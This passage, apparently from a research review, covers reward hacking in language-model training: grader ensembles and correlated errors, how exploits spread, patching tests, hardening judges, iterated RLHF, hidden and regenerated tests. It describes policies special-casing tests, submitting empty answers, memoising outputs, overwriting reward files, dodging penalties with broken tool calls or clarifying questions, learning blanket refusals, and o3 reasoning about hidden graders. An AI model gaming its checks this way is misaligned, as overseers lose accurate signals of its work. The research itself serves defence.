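In an early test of using several graders, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, selecting the best of many responses by the five models' average score eventually lowered the larger model's score. Selecting by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a variance penalty, prevented this decline. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent it.

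Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and found more limits. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

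In one summarisation experiment, graders built from the largest reward models tested each picked the best of many sampled summaries. The chosen summary beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single model. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses. Combining the ensemble's scores by average, median or penalised average made little difference.

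Even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, though only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality. When the reward was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the data the reward models learned from, and that all the models then extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

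Choosing judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on deciding how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows or contradicts. Each of three datasets contributed 1,000 items, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. Kohli measured the average correlation φ between two judges' errors and converted it into a number of effectively independent votes:

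effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation no number of judges could exceed about 2.6, and the first five already provided 1.96. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

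When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Many of these items are ambiguous, and none of the text was written to fool a judge, so the correlation could be higher or lower for a particular exploit.

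Correlation also changes how often the five judges reject honest work. Suppose the chance of rejection varies between right attempts but is the same for all five judges, and the judges' errors correlate at 0.39. In a standard model (the beta-binomial), with each judge still rejecting one right attempt in ten on average, a majority wrongly rejects about 7% of right attempts instead of 1%, and requiring unanimity rejects about 24% instead of 41%. Shared errors thus reduce the number of right attempts that unanimity rejects, but they also make it more likely that an exploit fools every judge.

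Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much averaging helps when judges give scores on a scale. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of two judges correlate at ρ on average, the error of an n-judge average has variance

v = σ²(1/n + ((n − 1)/n)ρ)

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors cuts the variance to a fifth of a single judge's variance, σ². If the correlation between the judges' errors is ρ = 0.39, averaging five cuts it only to about half, and no number of judges brings it below 0.39σ².

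They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If five judges all score a response 0.9, the response may be excellent, or it may be mediocre and overrated by all five. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a known answer.

The guarantee applies to a search that draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Ignoring any offset shared equally by all responses to a prompt, that score overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation. For eight responses, the bound is 2.04σ with one judge and 1.46σ with five judges at ρ = 0.39. It requires that errors average to zero over the responses being searched and that extreme errors be no more common than under a normal distribution.

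The guarantee also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided the errors still average to zero given everything seen so far. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the judges. Training moves the policy towards responses that the judges overrate, so errors that averaged to zero at the start may not later. A developer can use the bound to compare panels of judges for choosing among finished responses, but can't rely on it as a guarantee for a training run.

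To test such selection, they had five learned judges pick the best of 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Panels of five chose a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge. Six selection rules, including the best single judge, the plain average and the minimum, chose a right answer on 7.5% to 10.8% of problems, and none clearly beat the plain average. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, which left little room for differences. One of the six rules was *CARE* (2026), which models influences such as length and style that affect several judges at once. Gupta and Joshi report that *CARE* beat majority voting on most benchmarks in its own tests, which did not involve training a policy.

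### Training against an ensemble

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics without showing the grader the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of repeated answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

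Averaging the rewards from four evaluators (the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo) made the reward smoother. Accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the policy had found templates that most of the evaluators approved.

Averaging logarithms is stricter than averaging probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain average is about 75%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to 31%. A single low score could have cut the reward sharply, so the collapse suggests that the evaluators shared weaknesses. Because one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, the run doesn't show how four fixed, independent judges would have done. Showing the evaluator the right answer for only 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse, which agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof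 that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that averaging two judges' ratings worked less well than using the better judge alone. They trained another four-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with judges that rated each response against a list of criteria. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations. Training raised the score to 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of the two judges' ratings.

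The score rose to 0.347 when they discarded the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. Their method gives such a response the average reward of its group, so its advantage is zero. In the five-judge example, an exploit with three votes would then be neither directly reinforced nor penalised, whereas requiring unanimity would penalise it whenever another attempt passed. The method would not discard an exploit that all the judges scored highly.

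Their best version scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. These gains may not come only from better medical answers, because GPT-4o-mini scored the benchmark and was also one of the training judges they tried. On a set of hard science questions with known answers, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The judges also shared a bias toward longer responses, which disagreement between them would not reveal. Under each of the four judges for which Liu and colleagues give figures, the average response grew from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742.

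False rejections shared by several graders can also do damage. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. They made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, so that guessing would score less on average than saying "I don't know".

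The training set included twelve questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that the models answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. After training, the two models refused to answer 85% and 95% of questions outside the training set about former-state capitals they had known. With single judges, the refusal rates were 53% to 82% and 89% to 98%, so the vote did not protect against these refusals.

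Refusing spread for the same reason an exploit does: "I don't know" earned 0.5 every time, while right answers about former states earned almost nothing. The models had not lost the knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained with single judges, the models gave the right capital for at least 90% of the questions they had refused. Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, developers collect answers that the untrained model gives consistently or that an audit confirms, and count how many the judges reject for each type of question. For an ensemble, developers should count rejections by the combined verdict as well as by each judge.

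Gupta and Joshi's survey lists methods for combining judges as untested in reinforcement learning. Runs by Rentschler and Roberts, Liu and colleagues, and Yue and Vance test some of these methods, but they cover only an average, a disagreement filter and a majority vote. No published run appears to have compared an average, a random draw, a majority vote and unanimity on the same exploit.

Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task would suit such a test. A researcher could make five copies of the checker, plant the "python" error in three of them and train the same model under each rule. The five-judge table predicts that learning would collapse under majority voting, as it did when a single checker always accepted the word, and that unanimity would prevent the exploit. A checker drawn at random would accept the word 60% of the time, between the 50% rate that left learning nearly normal and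 the 80% rate that caused a long delay. Comparing the random draw with averaging would show whether a fixed score of 0.6 spreads the exploit faster, as the group-of-eight calculation implies for hard tasks.

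## Retraining or replacing the grader during training

Most of the graders discussed so far stay the same for a whole training run. A developer who discovers an exploit partway through can change the grader to lower the exploit's acceptance rate, *a*. Once *a* falls below *s*, the pass rate of the other rollouts, the exploit's share starts to shrink.

The rate at which a fixed grader accepts wrong responses can change during training, because the policy can move towards variants of an exploit that pass more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that used no reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

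### Repair time against spreading time

A repair helps most if it arrives before the exploit has spread. Suppose an exploit starts at 1% of rollouts, the other attempts pass 20% of the time throughout, and the learning rate is such that an always-accepted exploit needs 100 steps to reach half of rollouts. The growth equation of Rad and colleagues then gives these times:

| Exploit's share of rollouts | Step, if the grader always accepts it | Step, if the grader accepts it half the time |
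|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46 | 121 |
| 5% | 75 | 197 |
| 10% | 86 | 225 |
| 50% | 100 | 259 |
| 95% | 117 | 331 |

A developer whose audits reveal the always-accepted exploit in 5% of rollouts has 25 steps to fix the grader before half of rollouts use it, or about four hours if each step takes ten minutes. Noticing it at 2% would allow 54 steps. If the grader accepts the exploit only half the time, the developer has 62 steps from the 5% mark, about two and a half times as many as the 25. An always-accepted exploit that starts out rarer takes longer to reach 5% but then needs the same 25 steps to reach half.

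The time is shortest on tasks that no honest attempt solves. There the equation has an exact solution, and the time an always-accepted exploit needs to grow from share h₁ to share h₂ is

t = (2/η)(φ(h₂) − φ(h₁)), where φ(h) = (2h − 1)/√(h(1 − h))

With the same learning rate, the exploit goes from 5% to half in about 14 steps. Small groups would slow this somewhat.

Recovery also takes longer after a late repair. Suppose the repaired grader always rejects the exploit. If the developer made the repair at step 100 instead of step 75, the exploit's share of rollouts would take about 81 more steps to fall from half back to 5%. The share falls more slowly than it rose because the gap between a and s is 0.2 after the repair, down from 0.8. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the same fall would take 25 steps.

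The developer can also pause the run while repairing the grader, which stops the exploit from spreading in the meantime, or reload a checkpoint from before it spread. Reloading discards the legitimate progress made since that checkpoint, so less is lost when the developer notices the exploit early.

### Patching a test suite

A test suite is usually the easiest grader to repair. Adding an assertion that `second_largest([10, 20, 30])` equals 20 makes the special-cased program fail. Because the suite is deterministic, it now rejects that program every time, where before it rewarded it every time. If the task also shows the policy the new assertion, however, the policy may write another branch for it.

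Determinism also makes the repair easy to check, because running the new suite once on a stored copy of the exploit shows whether the exploit still passes. With a judge whose verdicts vary, the same assurance takes many gradings.

Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes such a repair in the training of Composer, the coding model in the company's editor. The training process originally discarded any example with a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

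Another exploit was subtler and harder to define. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are sometimes the right response, so a rule rejecting all of them would also reject good behaviour. An exact patch needs a condition that separates the exploit from honest work, and a wrong output for a known input is one of the few conditions that clearly do this.

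Large training runs need many such patches. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, describes auditing the training tasks before launch and throughout the run. During the run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 task repositories and also changed the surrounding software. Some public task sets gave away answers. SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, exposed the original fix through the project's version history, and SWE-rebench V2 returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Other tasks were broken, such as problems with empty descriptions.

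A patch can also damage a working suite. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the known correct solution. On a task with such a test, honest work would stop earning reward, so s could fall to zero and any remaining exploit would be the only way to earn reward. Every patched suite needs to accept a correct solution as well as reject the exploit. With that check, an automatic loop in the same audit repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

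*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a fuller version of such a loop. A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the target reward without doing the task. A judge decides whether a successful attempt was an exploit or a legitimate solution. If it was an exploit, a "fixer" model repairs the environment, and the loop accepts the change only after validating it. The hacker then attacks the repaired version. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), this loop cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

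*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes repeating a similar search until the attacking agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment. The agent found many exploits that the developers hadn't seen in training. Searches like this shorten the repair time because they find exploits before the run starts. The MiMo developers also kept auditing during training, which matters because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

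### Hardening a judge

Developers can repair a judge by fine-tuning it on responses that fooled it, but they can't specify its new behavior as exactly as they can a test's. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that make judges approve wrong answers. They took candidates from the judges' own likely outputs, because a policy might produce similar text during training. They then fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers in untidy formats and half wrong answers, many of which used the discovered strings.

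To test how hardening the grader affects training, Gupta and Joshi trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps. The grader was either the original Qwen3-30B or a hardened version. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, and each run produced 8,000 responses. The original grader wrongly accepted an average of 655 responses per run, and the hardened one wrongly accepted 42. A few bad runs raised the original grader's average, and the medians were 168 and 40.

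Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 responses. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed, as did three of ten on grade-school problems. None of the 20 runs with the hardened judge did.

The policy found the exploits in the collapsed runs by itself, independently of the search. The most common was an empty response, which made up 88% of the original judge's false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Hardening nevertheless reduced the accepted empty responses from 11,594 to 74 across all 20 runs, which is encouraging because a developer can't expect to discover every exploit in advance. Two of the ten hardened runs on competition problems still drifted to very short responses.

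Hardening a judge on the wrong examples can make it easier to exploit. Before hardening, Omni-Judge, another judge in the study, accepted 30% of wrong answers when tested with strings discovered on other model families. Hardening it on ten strings spread across nine kinds of exploit cut this rate to 4%, but using the ten strings that had turned up most often raised it to 98%. A repaired judge therefore needs testing on exploits that were not in its fine-tuning data.

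Even the broader hardening left gaps. A new search among the hardened Qwen3-30B's own likely outputs found no working string in 807 attempts. But strings from a new search on other models still fooled Omni-Judge 31% of the time after simple hardening and 12.25% after the broader hardening. Gupta and Joshi report a range of 8.75% to 31% for fresh searches. A string that passes 12% of the time can still spread on problems where honest attempts pass less often. The policy in the competition runs was right 15% to 19% of the time on average, so its pass rate on many problems was probably below 12%.

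A judge that does well in such a test can fail in training for an unrelated reason. General-Verifier accepted fewer than 4% of the wrong answers in the original string tests, but all five training runs that used it as the grader collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier hallucinated one and approved the solution.

Li and colleagues hardened the judge before training began, so their results don't show how well hardening would work once a policy already uses an exploit. They also didn't test repeated hardening, in which a developer collects new exploits as the policy finds them and fine-tunes the judge again.

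### Retraining a reward model between rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. In iterated RLHF, people compare responses from the latest policy, the developer trains a new reward model on their choices, training continues with the new reward model, and the cycle repeats. If the policy has learned to write padded answers that the old model overrates, those answers appear in the comparisons, and people can mark them as worse.

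Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their main reward model had 70 million. A model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ended with 6,000 training steps. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

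The policy was trained to raise the smaller model's score. In the first round, the larger model's score turned negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and with every method a small gap between the two scores remained after the fourth.

The most robust method was to train each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and to restart the policy from its original weights in every round. Training on only the newest comparisons worked less well. Older comparisons probably help because they train the reward model to penalise exploits the policy has stopped using. Without them, a new reward model might reward those exploits again.

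Restarting the policy matters because retraining the grader lowers a but leaves the exploit's share, h, unchanged. Policies that continued from their last weights had to unlearn earlier exploits under the new reward model, and they failed to recover after going wrong a second time. Their average score from the larger model never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that started each round from a blend of old and new weights improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original weights makes the exploit rare again for each new grader, but the policy also loses its legitimate progress and has to repeat it.

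Wolf and colleagues also combined reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores or using the lowest. With the small reward models, this did little better than using the newest one alone. With models of 160 million parameters, both methods came close to the results of pooling all the data. Pooling requires more reward-model training each round, while the ensembles require running several models on every rollout.

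### Alternating with an oracle

A developer can also replace the flawed grader with an oracle on some training steps, without changing the grader itself. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic task, using an exact checker as the oracle and alternating it with their near-miss and keyword checkers.

When grader errors had only stalled learning, using the oracle on one step in ten let the policy improve almost as it would with an accurate grader, but later. For the "python" keyword, which had made accuracy collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, while using the oracle on every second step prevented it. Each step graded 256 responses, so 500 steps required 12,800 oracle gradings at one step in ten, 64,000 at every second step, and 128,000 with the oracle throughout.

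Averaging over the steps helps explain the difference. If the oracle grades one step in ten, a wrong response that the flawed checker always accepts and the oracle always rejects is accepted 90% of the time on average. Honest attempts can beat it only by being right more than 90% of the time, which is about the level the models reached with an accurate grader. If the oracle grades every second step, the average falls to 50%, which honest attempts can exceed much earlier. This agrees with the earlier result that the policy also learned almost normally when the grader rewarded "python" at random half the time.

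The policy usually kept the trigger despite the oracle and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed checker ended up accepting nearly all the wrong responses. The flawed checker passes a response with the trigger whether or not its answer is right, and the oracle rewards a correct response equally with or without the trigger, so including it never lowers the reward. Once every response contains the trigger, the steps with the flawed checker produce equal rewards and no update, and all the learning comes from the oracle steps. Training recovers, but the model keeps writing the trigger.

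Alternating between the grader and an oracle works only if the oracle is practical to use. For arithmetic the oracle is a short program, but for open-ended work it might be an expert's review. A special-cased program can't be correct, so it is closer to the case that needed the oracle on every second step.

### When the policy shapes its next grader

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining a reward model on the policy's own responses creates a feedback loop that can make exploitation worse. They write the reward model's score as the response's true value plus an error. Training raises the score, so it pushes the policy both towards better responses and towards responses the reward model overrates. It pushes especially towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's data. Retraining may then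 correct the error for those responses, but the policy can already have moved to others whose scores are unreliable. They call the result alignment collapse.

Standard training treats each reward model as fixed and ignores the policy's effect on the next one. Gauthier and colleagues derive what a policy would maximise if its training took that effect into account:

effective reward = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

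r(y) is the current score of response y, and I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters from giving y slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the direction in those parameters that most raises the average score of the policy's responses. The second term estimates how much training the reward model on y would raise or lower the policy's future scores. If people judge an overrated response correctly, retraining lowers its score and the scores of responses like it, so the term is negative.

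Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of this term to the reward. In its simplest form, the correction is

−γ(r(y) − U(y))‖∇r(y)‖²

where U(y) is the true value, γ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's weights. Suppose γ times that factor is 0.5. An exploit with a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.3 drops to 0.6, while an honest response with a score of 0.7 and a true value of 0.8 rises to 0.75. The honest response now earns more.

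This version requires an oracle for U(y). Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that needs no oracle and instead uses the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered the score, the correction lowers it further.

The evidence for the collapse comes from small simulations in which a known formula gives the true value. When the reward model was a small neural network, standard iterated training moved towards the best action and then drifted away from it, while training with the oracle-based correction reached it. Using a network with eight times as many units per layer largely removed the problem, and so did training the small network on all past data instead of a short recent window. The benefit of keeping past data agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding about pooling comparisons. The argument therefore applies mainly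 to reward models that are too small for the task or are trained only on recent rounds.

The language model test is weaker evidence. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations of one prompt each, retraining only the last layer of the reward model. They then used another language model to compare answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the oracle-based correction beat standard iterated training in 63.22% of comparisons and the oracle-free version did so in 54.63%, with 374 ties.

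The training oracle in this test was a copy of the original model, and it preferred responses whose text was more predictable to it. Predictability is a poor measure of truthfulness, which the final comparison measured, so it is unclear why the correction helped. The comparison also included no policy trained against a frozen reward model. It therefore shows that the correction improved iterated training in this one set-up, but not whether iterated training was worse than leaving the grader unchanged.

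Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison between a frozen grader and an updated one, in which the reward was a model's confidence in the policy's own answers. A frozen copy of the model was exploited near step 100, while a version that changed along with the policy held up for 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, graders updated this way also collapsed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that updating the policy and grader together may lead them to settle on an exploit that is harder to see.

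*Code-A1* (2026) trains two separate models with opposing goals to try to avoid such an outcome. One writes programs, and the other earns reward for writing valid tests that expose defects in them. If a single model did both jobs, it could earn reward by writing easy tests for its own code. The separation lets the test writer read the program it is testing, so it could in principle notice special-cased inputs. After training, a test writer with three billion parameters scored 15.29 on the paper's measure of test quality, while a model with seven billion parameters scored 14.72 without this training. These scores don't show how often the coding model exploited the tests.

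A suite that a developer patches by hand doesn't learn from the policy's responses, so the policy can't steer it in the way Gauthier and colleagues describe, but it can still move on to another loophole. Each exact patch lowers the acceptance rate a for one exploit and leaves the rates for all others unchanged, so the developer has to find and patch each new exploit before it spreads.

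## Hiding the tests and drawing new ones

A developer would have fewer exploits to patch if the policy couldn't fit its programs to the tests. To prevent this, the developer can hide the tests or generate new ones at every grading. Either way, the policy can't see the inputs its program will face, but the two measures change different terms in the growth equation. Hiding a fixed suite makes exploits harder to find, which lowers their initial share h. It doesn't change the verdict on any program, so an exploit the policy does find keeps the same acceptance rate a, whereas generating new inputs lowers a.

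### What hiding a fixed suite changes

Suppose the three assertions for `second_largest` stay the same but no longer appear in the task. The policy can't copy inputs it has never seen, so it will almost never write the program that special-cases them. If it did, that program would still pass every time.

A model could still find other wrong programs that pass. One removes duplicates from the list and returns the lower median (the middle value, or the lower of the two middle values). When a list has two or three distinct values, the lower median is also the second-largest value. All three hidden assertions use lists of that kind, so the program passes. It returns 2 instead of 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but the suite doesn't include a list that long. Honest attempts can never earn more reward than this program, because it always passes the hidden suite.

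Hiding the tests helps because the policy may then never find such a program. If hiding them cuts an exploit's frequency from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 100,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 12,800 rollouts falls from 72% to 12%. The protection is weaker in a longer run or for a trick that works on many tasks.

A policy can learn a hidden rule from the verdicts, as the bonus for "silver" showed. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a language-model judge. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected with the task took longer to exploit.

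Benchmarks that use hidden tests can make hiding look more effective in training than it is. *SpecBench* (2026) sets 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, and gives the agent one test suite while withholding another. It measures cheating by the difference between the two pass rates, so a program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the withheld ones has a gap of 35 points. The measure works because the agent never receives the withheld results. If a developer used them as the reward, training would favour any program that passes the withheld tests, including incorrect ones. The gap could then close without the programs becoming correct.

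The same caution applies to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered tests so that they contradicted the written task. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 did so on 54% of one set of software repair tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero across the models evaluated. An agent can hardly satisfy an altered test that it can't see, so the result is good evidence that hiding tests blocks special-casing. But the models had already finished training, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from being graded by hidden tests.

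Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only access to the tests restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still special-case them. In training, a lower honest pass rate s gives any exploit that still passes a larger advantage over honest solutions.

Hiding tests is especially harmful when they check something the task never mentions. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites a review of SWE-bench, a public set of software repair tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that require the output to contain a typing error from the original code. A policy that can read such a test can at least see this requirement. If the test is hidden, an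 honest attempt has almost no chance of passing, so s is close to zero and even an unreliable exploit can spread.

### Drawing new inputs at each grading

Now suppose the grader makes up three new lists each time it grades a program and compares the program's results with those of a correct reference program. A correct program passes whatever the lists contain. The table shows how often each program passes if the lists contain random whole numbers from −10 to 10.

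| Program | Three fixed tests, visible or hidden | Three new lists of three numbers | Three new lists of five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Special-cases the three fixed tests | 100% | 0.009% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Returns the lower median of the distinct values | 100% | 100% | 0.013% |

The special-cased program returns −7 for any list it doesn't recognise, so it passes only when the right answer is −7 on all three lists. Its acceptance rate a is practically zero, while correct solutions pass as often as before. New inputs therefore lower the exploit's reward without limiting the reward for correct solutions, which randomly flipping every verdict can't do.

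The lower-median program passes every time if the grader draws only lists of three numbers, however many lists it draws. When a generator's inputs all share some feature, an exploit can survive as easily as it would against a fixed suite. For this task, the lists should vary in length and include repeated values.

New inputs can also remove an entrenched exploit. The earlier group of seven special-cased programs and one correct solution produced no update under the fixed suite. With new lists, the correct solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each special-cased program gets −0.38.

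Wrong programs that fail only on rare inputs need more draws. A program that fails on a fraction f of inputs passes k independent draws with probability

a = (1 − f)^k

When f = 5%, the program passes three draws 86% of the time, 20 draws 36% of the time and 60 draws 5% of the time. More draws take more computing time but never cause a correct program to fail if the inputs and expected outputs are valid.

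If the same three random inputs are used for the whole run, the average acceptance rate doesn't change, but the suite always accepts such a program on about 86% of tasks and always rejects it on the others. As with the judge that approved empty responses, the average can hide tasks where honest attempts can never catch up. With new draws, honest attempts can overtake the program on any task once more than 86% of them are correct.

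This approach needs a source of expected outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) asks a language model to write an input generator for each programming problem, with separate methods for edge cases and for small, large and sample inputs. Every call to a method returns a new random input. The expected outputs come from agreement among human solutions. If the generator produces inputs that break the problem's rules, or the human solutions share a mistake, the grader may reject correct programs. Developers therefore need to run known correct solutions on many generated inputs before training.

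Multi-step SWE is a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, 18 of which ask an agent to speed up functions in existing software libraries without changing their output. A step earns reward only if the output is correct and the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Before releasing the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders. In one attack, a function stored its outputs and returned them when the same inputs came up again. This made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution.

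They fixed this by changing the inputs on every timed call. The graders for these tasks now generate inputs at grading time and use different ones to test correctness and speed, so a function can't reuse answers it stored during the correctness check. Some other tasks rely on official test suites that anyone can download. For those, the graders add altered versions of the tests, such as Ethereum transactions with different balances.

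New inputs didn't stop some of the other attacks. A background process could overwrite the file that held the reward, and another program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. Zeng and colleagues blocked these attacks by restricting what the graded program could read and write. They tested each repair against the attack and a reference solution, but they didn't train a policy, so the benchmark doesn't show how much new inputs change what a policy learns.

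### Regrading an answer on a restated task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in training in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe trains and ask for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. For example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is to state that `train0` goes east. A checker that only compares the resulting labels with the examples accepts both answers.

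Their stricter checker gives the trains and cars new names, leaves the colours and other properties unchanged, and applies the same answer to the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works, but the shortcut fails because no train is called `train0` any more. They call this an isomorphic check because the two versions of the task have the same logical structure.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the model Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker. In the run trained with the simple checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until around step 250. After that, the simple checker's reward kept climbing while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is direct evidence that changing the checker can keep an exploit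 from spreading, although it comes from one run per checker on one kind of task.

They also tested finished models for the shortcut with the renamed tasks. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini used it on 59 of these tasks with high reasoning effort and on none with low effort. The models that had not trained with RLVR never used it. Two Olmo 3 models that had trained with RLVR never used it either, so training with checkable rewards doesn't always produce the shortcut. A later version with more reinforcement learning used it 13 times in 1,000 tasks.

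If the new names were the same at every grading, a policy could in principle evade the check by listing the trains under both sets of names. It would be unlikely to discover the second set from verdicts alone, but if it did, the trick would work every time. Choosing random names for each grading prevents this.

Renaming also can't catch a rule that fits the examples by coincidence. If every eastbound train in the examples happened to have a short car, a rule about short cars would still pass after any renaming. The grader would need new trains, labelled by the true rule, to expose it.

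A similar method might help with learned graders, which have no test inputs to vary. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain depended on wording. A developer could grade a fresh paraphrase of each response during training so that exploits tied to particular phrases earn reward less often. Paraphrasing might also damage correct answers, so the developer would need to paraphrase and grade known good responses before the run.

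### What models do when they can't see the rule

A policy that reasons before it answers may try to work out a rule it can't read. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked this behaviour during part of the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. The post defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. An automated monitor looked for it in the model's written reasoning at successive stages of training.

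In alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. Metagaming in general also rose in evaluations of difficult engineering work. In one test with an impossible software task, the model considered in its reasoning whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround. Later versions also searched their environment more often for a grader they assumed was there.

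These guesses can be wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still conclude that it rewards obeying dangerous instructions. More reasoning about graders also didn't lead to more successful cheating, which stayed very rare across the training environments.

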